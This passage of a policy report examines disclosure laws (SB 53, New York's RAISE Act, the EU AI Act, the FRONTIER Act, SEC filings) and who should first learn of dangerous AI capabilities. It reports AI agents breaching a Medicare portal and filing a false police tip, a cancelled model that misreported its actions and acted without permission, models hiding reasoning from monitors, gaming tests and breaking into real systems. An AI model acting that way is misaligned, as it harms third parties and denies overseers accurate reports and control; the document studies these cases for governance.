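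This definition fits Mythos badly. A criminal who uses a model to find a flaw in hospital software and then personally directs the attack is overseeing it. The danger of such misuse is therefore arguably not a catastrophic risk under the law, even though it was a main reason for keeping Mythos off the market.

Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk is reportable once it has happened. An incident is reportable without harm only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The legislature seems to have wanted more reporting than this, because its findings describe reporting as a way to respond when "advanced capabilities emerge".

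Shareholders' losses don't count towards the $1 billion, because the law excludes any "loss of value of equity". If news of a model cut the value of security companies by $2 billion and did no other damage, there would be no incident to report. New York's law and the main federal bill contain the same exclusion.

The internal-use summaries are closer to an early warning. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February 2026. The state could have learned of the model five weeks later if the company's summaries were due at the end of March, but about three weeks after the public did if they were due at the end of January and April.

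A summary may also reveal little about what a model can do, because it covers the danger from using the model inside the company, which could be small even if the model can hack at an expert level. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what developers must disclose about internal models. They suggest that developers report sudden jumps in capability in areas such as cyber-offence, and publish scores on selected tests after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever is sooner.

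The deadline for a transparency report depends on what counts as deployment. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model when it makes it available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Some Glasswing partners had used Mythos for several weeks before Anthropic published its system card on 7 April. They were looking for flaws in their own software, which seems to count as use, but Anthropic could argue that they were mainly helping to evaluate the model. The same exception might cover an investor given access to examine a model before buying shares.

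These provisions give California's regulators no right to see more of the transparency report than the public does. A lab that removes a passage to protect trade secrets or public safety must explain the redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years, but it does not have to send that text to the state.

An employee can warn officials before the company does. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they reasonably believe that the company poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may report this before any harm occurs to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and no contract can forbid it. A finance employee who knew that the chief executive had shown a dangerous model to a fund before telling any official would probably have to rely on California's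 general whistleblower law, because finance staff don't usually work on those risks.

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must normally share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. Some directors of private companies represent investors, so a safety warning could reach an investor's representative before it reaches a regulator.

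The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, so secrecy terms in such a contract could override some of these duties. Its penalties are also small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, while Anthropic raised $65 billion in its May funding round.

### New York and Illinois

The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. On 27 March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that settled the text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

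The amendment, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of California's definitions, its internal-use summaries and its transparency reports. But it cuts the deadline for reporting an incident from 15 days to 72 hours. That period begins when a developer determines that an incident has occurred, or earlier if it has learned enough to reasonably believe so, which means it can't gain time by putting off a formal conclusion. A developer also needs the state's agreement to submit internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly.

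New York will collect a list of each lab's owners, which California doesn't. A private lab must name everyone who holds 5% or more of it, or did so in the previous five years, while a publicly traded lab must name only holders of 50% or more. OpenAI would have to identify its largest investors, but Anthropic, which went public in November, would probably not have to name anyone.

Illinois became the third state with such a law in early July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Illinois Senate Democrats announced that developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Illinois also requires annual independent audits, which the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) expects to begin in 2028.

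### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act can require a lab to notify the Commission before it has finished training a model. The lab has two weeks to do so once the model meets the Act's test for systemic risk, or once the lab knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations meets the test, a tenth of the American threshold. Labs plan their computing budgets in advance, so they usually know before training ends that a model will meet the test. But the notification only has to show that the model meets the test, and need not describe any dangerous ability the lab has found.

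The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, sets out the detailed timetable for reporting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the chapter might also shape expectations outside Europe. ITPro reported that Google and OpenAI agreed to the code, while Meta refused, citing "legal uncertainties". Developers that refuse must still report serious incidents without undue delay under the Act, but they have to find their own way to show that they comply.

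A signatory must finalize its safety framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the European market, then give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The framework must estimate when one of the company's models will exceed the highest level of danger any of them has reached so far. In 2023 Anthropic gave prospective investors a forecast of its future models' capabilities, and European officials are now entitled to a forecast that covers the dangers.

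The model report is due by the time of release. It contains test results, the company's reasons for judging the risks acceptable, and its plans for developing the model over the next six months. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can submit an interim report and take up to 15 more business days to submit the full one. Customers could then have a model for three weeks before officials get the full report.

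The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. Signatories have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of fundamental rights law. These periods start when the company first knows or reasonably suspects that its model was involved.

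According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or access to a model. Models released before August 2025 must comply by August 2027. The independent experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, so they evidently doubted it could handle the work at its existing size.

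The Act has a separate duty to report incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, and draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) treats the two duties separately. The Act largely excludes models that a company uses only for its own internal processes. A lab that kept a dangerous model for research and never offered it in Europe might not have to send the AI Office a model report.

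### The Medicare breach and the Philadelphia tip

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was at least 63 days (30 June to 1 September), more than four times California's reporting limit.

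That limit probably didn't apply, because nobody is known to have been injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that would count. New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition of an incident would have given the same result. Even a valid report would have gone to a California office, which may pass reports to the US federal government and state agencies but has no duty to warn the Australian government.

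The European code is a better candidate. It covers serious cybersecurity breaches, OpenAI had agreed to it, and its passages on incidents do not limit them to those in Europe. If the agent ran on a model that OpenAI sold there, and the breach was serious enough, the company had five days from learning of the model's involvement to tell the AI Office. OpenAI could reasonably have argued that the breach was not serious enough, because its effects were minor. The Commission also could not yet enforce the duty in June. The AI Office is in Brussels, so this report too would have gone to the wrong government.

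Australia's data breach law generally requires the organisation that holds personal data to notify people of a serious breach. This works badly if only the intruder knows about the breach. A useful rule for AI agents would require the developer to tell the victim when its agent causes a breach, but none of the laws discussed here requires this.

In the other case, which involved no break-in, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked it as spam and later called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026).

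No reporting duty described here seems to have applied. The tip did no serious harm, and false reports to the police are not among the crimes that SB 53 mentions. Haiku is also Anthropic's smallest line of models, so this model may not have been large enough to count as a frontier model. A shorter deadline would have done little to reduce any delay before Anthropic noticed, because the deadlines run only from when a company discovers or suspects an incident. For cases like this one, requiring companies to keep and check records of what agents do would help more than a 72-hour limit.

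### Bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925. It turns one part of a broader discussion draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, wrote that draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, dated 2 June. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July. The bill had not become law by early December. If it has not done so when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

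The bill would fill several gaps in SB 53. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes helping someone build a "cyber weapon", so a human attacker's involvement would matter less. Theft of model weights and loss of control would be reportable within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but an agent that enters a government portal without permission could well qualify. The Philadelphia tip might too, so officials could receive reports of many trivial mistakes. Reports would go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, so Australia would still depend on the US government to pass them on.

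The bill also covers restricted releases such as Glasswing. A developer that gives a model to partners under confidentiality terms for security reasons could delay its public transparency report, but it would have to send the report to the Under Secretary by the time the partners get the model. A strategic investor among those partners therefore could not start using the model before the government had the risk assessment.

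Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a bill that would require labs with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would send its reports to the Under Secretary and the lab at the same time. If it found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary. This could make a dangerous capability reportable before any incident or release, and the lab could not hold back the report while deciding what to do.

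The commerce secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for an initial period of up to 45 days. The developer could challenge the order in court. No other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds, which would make it harder to repeat the 90-minute ultimatum that Anthropic received in June.

The federal bill would override state duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, and its summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. State attorneys general could ask to receive the federal reports and help enforce the law. The bill is stronger than the state laws on most points, but it would prevent states from adopting tougher rules in these areas.

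Another bipartisan pair, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, proposed compulsory government testing in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a certain computing threshold to submit models to a Department of Energy programme before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Further congressional proposals in 2026 included a Senate draft that would let officials block models, a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell and House plans in November. None of these was law by December.

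### Designs for reporting a capability

Researchers proposed direct reporting of capabilities before any of the American laws existed. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, by O'Brien and colleagues, proposed an early-warning system in which a lab or anyone else who found a dangerous capability would tell one government coordinator, who would alert those able to reduce the danger. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), by Kolt and colleagues, proposed sharing safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society, and varying the detail by recipient.

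Legislators have adopted much of the reporting system that O'Brien and colleagues proposed, but little of their proposal for what should prompt a report. California and New York each have one office that receives reports, lets members of the public submit them, and keeps them confidential. But both states require reports of incidents, whereas O'Brien and colleagues wanted officials to be told while there was still time to prepare. President Biden's order on reporting safety tests, since revoked, was the closest American law came to this.

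A practical reason to require reports of incidents rather than capabilities is that a company and a regulator can usually agree that someone has died, but may argue for months about whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. A legislature could avoid some of that argument by using the company's own thresholds. SB 53 already requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so a law could give them 72 hours to report that a model has crossed one. But companies would then have a reason to set their thresholds high or to delay the tests that would show a model has crossed them.

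*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of advanced AI, using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### Whether a lab could brief investors first

Suppose a large lab's staff have just begun to use an unreleased model, and on 1 March 2027 the lab learns that the model can take over a power grid's control systems. The lab shows the result to a major shareholder on 2 March under a confidentiality agreement and releases the model on 1 June. The table assumes that nothing goes wrong before the release and that each bill is fully in force.

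| Law or bill | When officials would have to hear about the capability | Does it forbid the briefing on 2 March? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Around the end of May, if the lab treats it as a catastrophic risk from internal use; otherwise by 1 June, with the public | No |
| AI Act and Code of Practice | By 1 June, or 22 June for the full report | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Around the end of May, or within 72 hours if a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk | No |
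| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Before 1 June, through government testing | No |

The shareholder could know about the result for about three months before any current law required the lab to tell a regulator. The FRONTIER Act could shorten this to a few days, but only if the verifier learned of the result quickly and judged the danger imminent. Its rule on confidential releases wouldn't help, because the shareholder would only watch a demonstration and wouldn't have the model available for use. A power to block models, as in the Senate draft, would restrict their release but wouldn't necessarily delay a conversation with a shareholder. It could make that conversation more valuable to the shareholder, who would want to know early that officials might ban the product.

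SB 53 and the RAISE Act limit what the lab may tell the shareholder. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whether public or private. If the lab told the shareholder that its safeguards had solved the problem when its tests showed otherwise, it could face a state penalty as well as a fraud claim.

New York could go further without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could use that power to require labs to notify it before they describe a dangerous capability to any investor, and it will already have a list of each private lab's largest investors. A lab would probably challenge such a rule as going beyond what the legislature intended, and if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, that law would probably override the rule.

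## What the public is told and what it can claim to know

Most of the reports these laws require go only to officials. Everyone else learns about dangerous capabilities from what the labs publish, from leaks and from reporters. Since October 2026 they can also read Anthropic's securities filings.

A lab writes its own system cards and chooses which tests to describe. It usually publishes a card when it releases a model, so an unreleased model usually has none. Company announcements are shorter and also serve as advertising. A leak, such as Anthropic's draft about Mythos, can show what staff wrote before anyone softened it, but outsiders see only the leaked pages. Reporters can find out what a lab would rather keep quiet, though readers often can't check their sources. A prospectus carries the most legal risk, because buyers can sue even over an honest mistake.

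### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

The public learned from a newspaper that an OpenAI model had failed safety tests. On 28 September, Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not always tell users the truth about what it had and had not done. She said it was also worse than its predecessor about continuing with tasks without asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

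These faults are propensities rather than capabilities. But the model was also better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so it could do more damage when it exceeded its instructions.

OpenAI confirmed the decision to other news organisations later that day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jain had given the Journal an interview, so the company evidently cooperated with the story and may have preferred to release the news that way. It is not known whether OpenAI would otherwise have announced the decision or had told any official or investor beforehand.

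Readers of these reports learned what kinds of test the model had failed, but not by how much. "Higher levels of deception" could mean that it misled users in two tasks out of a thousand instead of one, or in two hundred. A system card, usually published at release, would normally give some figures, and California law would have required a transparency report by the release date. OpenAI cancelled the release, so neither was due. The public may therefore learn least about the models whose test results most worried their developers.

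### The Axios report on unreleased models

Eight weeks later, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates described models that were far more powerful than anything on sale and difficult or even impossible to contain in internal tests. Staff were arguing over whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and some insiders wanted to stop training new ones.

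The sources attributed the problem partly to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for passing tests and can teach it to cheat when cheating earns a higher score. They also reported that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

Neither company's published reply disputed the account. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and added that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

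Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, so the account is hard to dismiss as one unhappy employee's opinion. But worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter, and the claims are general. For example, a model described as hard to contain might have escaped from a weak test environment or defeated the company's best defences. Readers can reasonably conclude that people inside both labs seriously disagree about safety, but they can't tell how dangerous any particular model is.

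Outsiders can check some of the evidence. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Anyone with the right training can check a proof without trusting Anthropic. The proof shows how well the model can reason about mathematics, but not whether Anthropic can control it.

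### Risk factors in Anthropic's prospectus

The Axios article appeared five days after Anthropic's shares began trading. People who had bought the shares could already have read about similar dangers in the "risk factors" section of the prospectus, where a company lists what could reduce the value of their investment. This section filled 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It ran to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*).

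A few passages describe things that models have already done or can do:

- Anthropic's most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people trying to develop chemical, biological or other weapons, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).
- Four models got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed an individual's personal information.
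- The company's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic therefore warned that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.
- The models write a growing share of Anthropic's code and increasingly carry out its research, including research on safety. A misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in its successors.

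The statement about weapons is important because a company seldom tells investors that its product could already help someone commit mass murder. But it doesn't identify the models or specify how much they would help. Anthropic had already disclosed the break-ins by early September. In an assessment that month, it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems they broke into were real. In the prospectus, it told investors it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. Both statements can be true, but the assessment is more useful for judging what the models might do next.

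The prospectus was also milder than what some employees were saying. In September Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance above 10% within the decade and added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. The State of AI, a website, pointed out that Anthropic had been able to discuss such dangers for years with little consequence, but would soon have to describe them in a document its officers and directors signed. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would word this. The lawyers wrote that "concerns have been raised", inside the company and elsewhere, that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

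Reporters found the warning extraordinary for a prospectus. Zvi Mowshowitz, who has followed Anthropic for years, thought the company was playing down the danger. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complained that the prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treated alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. Both reactions are fair, because the warning was stronger than those in other companies' filings but weaker than the one in Hubinger's post.

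Courts give companies some reason to be precise about what has already happened. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data, and it kept the flaw secret. In its next quarterly reports, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let a shareholder lawsuit proceed because a company can mislead investors by presenting a danger as hypothetical when it has already occurred. Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A lab that knows its model can help build a weapon therefore takes a legal risk if it tells investors only that a future model might.

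Nobody in government had verified Anthropic's warnings. Anthropic had to state on the cover of its prospectus that neither the SEC nor any other regulator had passed judgment on the document's accuracy. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, the company also listed the White House's pre-deployment framework among its regulatory risks. This means the prospectus treats a government test that might protect the public as a potential financial risk to shareholders.

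### What listed companies report about AI

Listed companies announce important events on Form 8-K and file an annual report on Form 10-K. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) at the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, examined how companies use these forms to discuss AI. They collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025.

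GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI language model, classified each filing that had enough readable text as positive, negative or neutral. It labelled 4,952 of these 7,440 filings positive (two thirds), 1,367 negative and 1,121 neutral. Most filings announced contracts, partnerships and financial results, and few discussed safety. The largest technology companies made few of the filings, with 14 from Amazon and 10 from Microsoft.

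The study is good evidence that investors hear more about AI deals than AI dangers through 8-K filings, but weaker evidence that companies are hiding dangers. A positive filing about a new contract can be accurate, and most of the 1,741 companies presumably use AI without developing frontier models. The proportion would also be more informative alongside the figure for 8-K filings on other subjects. OpenAI and Anthropic were private throughout the period, so the study could not show what either would have reported.

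Strauss and colleagues propose that the SEC explain which AI events are material, add an item for AI incidents to Form 8-K, require a section on AI in every annual report, and punish companies that exaggerate what their AI can do. They also want Congress to reverse parts of the JOBS Act, a 2012 law that made it easier for large companies to stay private. The law raised the threshold at which a company generally has to start public reporting from 500 shareholders of record to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or high-earning enough to count as accredited investors. A fund that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. The researchers would count the people behind each fund instead, and might cap private fundraising at $1 billion over a company's lifetime. With such a cap, Anthropic would have been a reporting company when the Mythos draft leaked, and OpenAI would be one now.

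Even so, the proposed 8-K item would not cover a dangerous capability by itself. The researchers deliberately based it on an AI system's effects on the business, such as when a model misprices loans or an outside supplier's model suddenly becomes unavailable. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, a listed company whose product depended on the model might have had to report the interruption. If Anthropic itself had been listed, it would have had to report the hacking ability that led to the shutdown only if that ability was already affecting its business. The proposal does suggest that companies watch for unusual changes in how often users get past a model's safeguards and consider whether to report them, which is the closest it comes to an early warning.

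In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which can't make rules, recommended a more modest reform. It wanted companies to define what they mean by AI, describe any board oversight of it, and report its material effects on their operations and customers. A lab could do all three without revealing what its next model can do.

### Delaying a public notice for security

Strauss and colleagues modelled their AI item on a rule the SEC adopted in 2023 for cyberattacks. Under Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, a listed company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, and the company may not unreasonably delay that decision. It must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but can leave out technical details that would hinder the repair.

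The Attorney General can postpone the notice by telling the SEC in writing that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first postponement can last up to 30 days, and a second can add 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, the Attorney General can add another 60 days, but only for a risk to national security. Any delay beyond 120 days needs the SEC's agreement.

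AT&T was the first company known to have used this procedure. In April 2024 it learned that hackers claimed to have copied records of its customers' calls and texts. The records covered nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved delays in May and June, and AT&T published its notice on 12 July, 84 days after it learned of the claim. AT&T disclosed both delays in the notice, so the public could see afterwards that officials had asked for time.

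Under a similar rule for dangerous capabilities, an official would weigh the danger to the public, which the general European test for delay leaves out. A lab that judged a discovery material would have four business days to publish it or persuade the Attorney General that a delay would be safer for the public. Software makers could write patches during the delay. It could last up to 120 days, which is longer than the 90 that security researchers usually allow but far too short to replace the world's encryption. The Attorney General is also a political appointee, who could approve a delay to spare the government or a favoured company embarrassment.

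The present rule covers only incidents that endanger the reporting company's own systems or the data on them. An AI agent that breaks into somebody else's computers does not trigger it, however serious the harm to the victim.

### Dangers that matter little to shareholders

All these filings depend on what is important to investors, and a danger can be grave for the public without being important to investors. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion, and there is one chance in a thousand that someone will use its model to cause $5 trillion of damage next year. The expected damage is $5 billion (0.001 × $5 trillion). But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so their expected loss is at most $1 billion, or 0.1% of the company's value, and share prices often move more than that in a day.

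Insurance might not cover the rest. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, as Nolan reported. The victims would bear most of the remaining loss, and their losses don't count toward what securities law requires a company to tell its investors.

A reasonable investor might still want to know about the danger, because the government could ban the model. If a ban would cut the lab's value by 20% and there was a 10% chance of one, the expected loss would be 2% of the lab's value, and the lab would find it much harder to call the danger immaterial. But officials are unlikely to ban a model for an ability they don't know about, so a lab that keeps them uninformed weakens the argument that it must inform investors.

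Filings are likely to work better for disclosing hacking abilities than biological ones. A model that finds software flaws is a valuable product and a threat to listed security companies, so investors follow its progress closely. Few customers would pay for help making a virus more infectious, so a lab that discovered this ability in its model might see no effect on its revenue.

### Information hazards

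A wider duty to publish would create its own dangers. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone cause it. One kind is a data hazard, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus, where the details themselves are dangerous. A general idea can be a hazard even without details if it shows someone a line of attack they had not considered. Repeating known facts can also draw attention to the ones most useful for causing harm. The December warning about encryption had a similar effect, because it prompted experts to guess at the weaknesses.

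Bostrom's categories suggest dividing a discovery into parts and deciding separately what to do with each.

| Information | Use to the public | Danger | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capability exists | People can prepare and question officials | Rivals and attackers learn that it is possible | Publish, unless nobody else suspects it and a repair is close |
| How severe the harm could be | Organisations can decide how much to spend on defence | Naming the weakest systems helps attackers choose targets | Publish in general terms |
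| The safeguards | Outsiders can judge whether the lab has been careful | Details help people get around them | Publish their type and their test results, but not how to defeat them |
| Who heard early, and when | Outsiders can spot an unfair advantage | Attackers may target the recipients | Publish once the repair is complete |
| Prompts, attack code and unpatched flaws | Very little, except to those making repairs | Attackers can use them directly | Tell only the people who can repair the damage |

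Anthropic broadly followed this division when it announced Mythos in April and withheld the details of unpatched flaws. Its joint statement with OpenAI on encryption gave the public much less information.

The hardest decision is whether a lab should disclose that a capability exists at all. If its competitors are a few months behind, they will soon discover the capability too, and secrecy mainly deprives defenders of a warning. If the lab has found an unexpected route to a biological weapon, even a vague announcement could prompt others to look for it. But the lab is poorly placed to make this decision alone, since it also has commercial reasons for secrecy. It could let a security agency or an independent evaluator see the evidence and decide whether to delay telling the public.

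### Publishing information about internal models

Charnock and colleagues apply similar reasoning to models that labs use for their own research. They divide what a lab could disclose into capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and weigh the benefits of publication against the risks. The table summarises the first three categories.

| Category | Examples of what a lab would disclose | Benefit | Risk |
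|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to models on sale; scores on public tests; share of the lab's internal computing that goes to internal models | Outsiders can see sudden jumps and the pace of progress | Rivals learn the lab's strategy and may speed up |
| Usage | Tasks; how long the model works without human direction; share of changes to training code that a human expert reviews | Outsiders can estimate how far an accident might spread | The lab reveals its working methods and may attract bad publicity |
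| Safeguards | Monitoring; attempts to fool the monitors; results of misalignment tests | Outsiders can see whether the lab has tested its protections | Attackers, or a misaligned model, could use the details to evade them |

Governance includes which uses of a model the lab forbids and roughly how many employees have access to it. The lab could probably publish much of this at little risk, because knowing that 300 people can use a model doesn't help anyone steal it.

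The researchers suggest that labs publish summaries backed by confidential detail. They also suggest telling auditors and regulators some sensitive facts about capabilities shortly before telling the public. Labs could publish the share of computing power they devote to internal models without revealing the total.

Public summaries are more credible if an outsider has tested what they describe. David Rein of the evaluation group METR recently spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents. He found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic did not know about and so could not have reported in its own summary.

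Charnock and colleagues accept that summaries can't remove the risk of embarrassment, but argue that disclosing worrying uses is still in a lab's interest because it can then deal with them before they cause a serious incident. This is their weakest argument, because a lab that notices a worrying use can stop it without telling anybody and avoid the bad publicity. A legal duty, or competition among labs to look responsible, would give it a stronger reason to publish.

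Under such a duty, cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra would not have ended OpenAI's obligations. If its staff had kept using the model for research, the company would still have had to publish the model's misalignment test results and how long it was allowed to work unsupervised.

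## The arguments over who should come first

Labs can legally choose much of the order in which people hear about a dangerous capability, so the choice is largely a moral one. Investors, governments and the public each have a good case for hearing early. Showing that any of them should hear first is harder, because it requires a reason to make the others wait.

### The case for investors

1. Investors own the company, so they lose money if its model causes a disaster or the government bans it.
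2. They pay for the safeguards, including the cost of any delay.
3. They can restrain managers who might otherwise release the model too soon.
4. People who own a risk, pay to reduce it and can restrain those who create it should be the first to learn of it.

Therefore, a lab should brief its investors first.

Investors can lose no more than the value of their shares, so people outside the company would bear most of the loss from a large enough disaster. Investors can reply that they could still lose money, and that someone about to put $100 million into a company deserves to know what might destroy it. That is a good reason to tell them before they invest, but it doesn't require telling them before officials.

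A lab can often raise money for security without describing the capability that made the spending necessary. But investors might refuse to finance a year's delay without knowing the reason, and the lab would then have to explain. Even so, raising money usually takes weeks, so the lab could tell a security agency the day before the first investor meeting with almost no disruption to its plans.

Another common objection is that investors may have little power to restrain managers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Money and Finance* explains that people who trade on a stock exchange deal with other investors, not with the company, and that a group of ethical investors is very unlikely to move the share price much. The objection is weaker for a private lab, because money from a funding round goes straight to the company and a few large backers can withhold it. Strauss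 and colleagues expect better disclosure to investors to "discipline AI deployment", though they want it to cover effects on the business and not "abstract capabilities". But investors with power over managers can also use it to speed them up, and have a financial reason to do so when a rival is close behind.

Even if investors have the power to refuse money or press for a delay, they need to hear in time to use it, not necessarily first. They could still use it if an official had heard an hour earlier. They would lose the chance to act before the government does, for example by selling shares before a ban, but that chance doesn't deserve protection. A more respectable use of the time would be to persuade managers to fix the problem before officials impose a clumsy remedy, but managers who already know about the problem can start fixing it without their investors.

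### The case for governments

1. Some people can use early knowledge of a dangerous capability to prevent severe harm to others, while others can use it only to make or save money.
2. Government bodies are among those who can prevent the harm.
3. Preventing severe harm to others matters more than making or saving money.
4. Telling investors first makes the harm more likely, because it uses up time and adds people who might leak the news.

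Therefore, a lab should tell the government before it tells investors.

Some investors can prevent harm too. A cloud provider that owns part of a lab may also guard the model's weights. The lab could tell the provider's security engineers early and its investment staff later, if the provider can stop the engineers from passing the information on.

Officials may be less able to help than this argument assumes. When a model finds a software flaw, the software's maker can do more about it than any agency, and a spy agency may prefer to exploit the flaw. That is consistent with the argument's principle that whoever can repair the damage should be told first, which sometimes means telling a company before the government. But a government can find out who else is exposed, and for a biological danger there may be no company that can fix the problem. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*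 supports reporting partly because governments are best placed to address some new risks.

A defender of property rights could object that the information belongs to the lab, which may share it with whomever it likes and has no general duty to rescue strangers. But the lab built the model, so it is not a bystander. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar argument that banks have at least a provisional duty to take precautions because financial crises hurt people outside the industry. A lab also imposes risks on people who have no say in its decisions.

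Finally, a few days' delay may do no harm if attackers are far from having the same capability, but a lab seldom knows how far away they are. Barnett recommends caution for a related reason: the point after which governments can no longer restrain AI may pass without anyone recognising it. If early notice has few drawbacks, even a small chance that the days matter justifies it. Labs may doubt that the drawbacks are few, however, after the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to respond in June.

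### The case for the public

1. A dangerous model puts people at risk who have not agreed to it.
2. People exposed to a serious risk have a claim to know about it, so that they can protect themselves or object.
3. Secrecy shields careless companies, and officials who fail to act.

Therefore, the public should hear no later than investors or officials.

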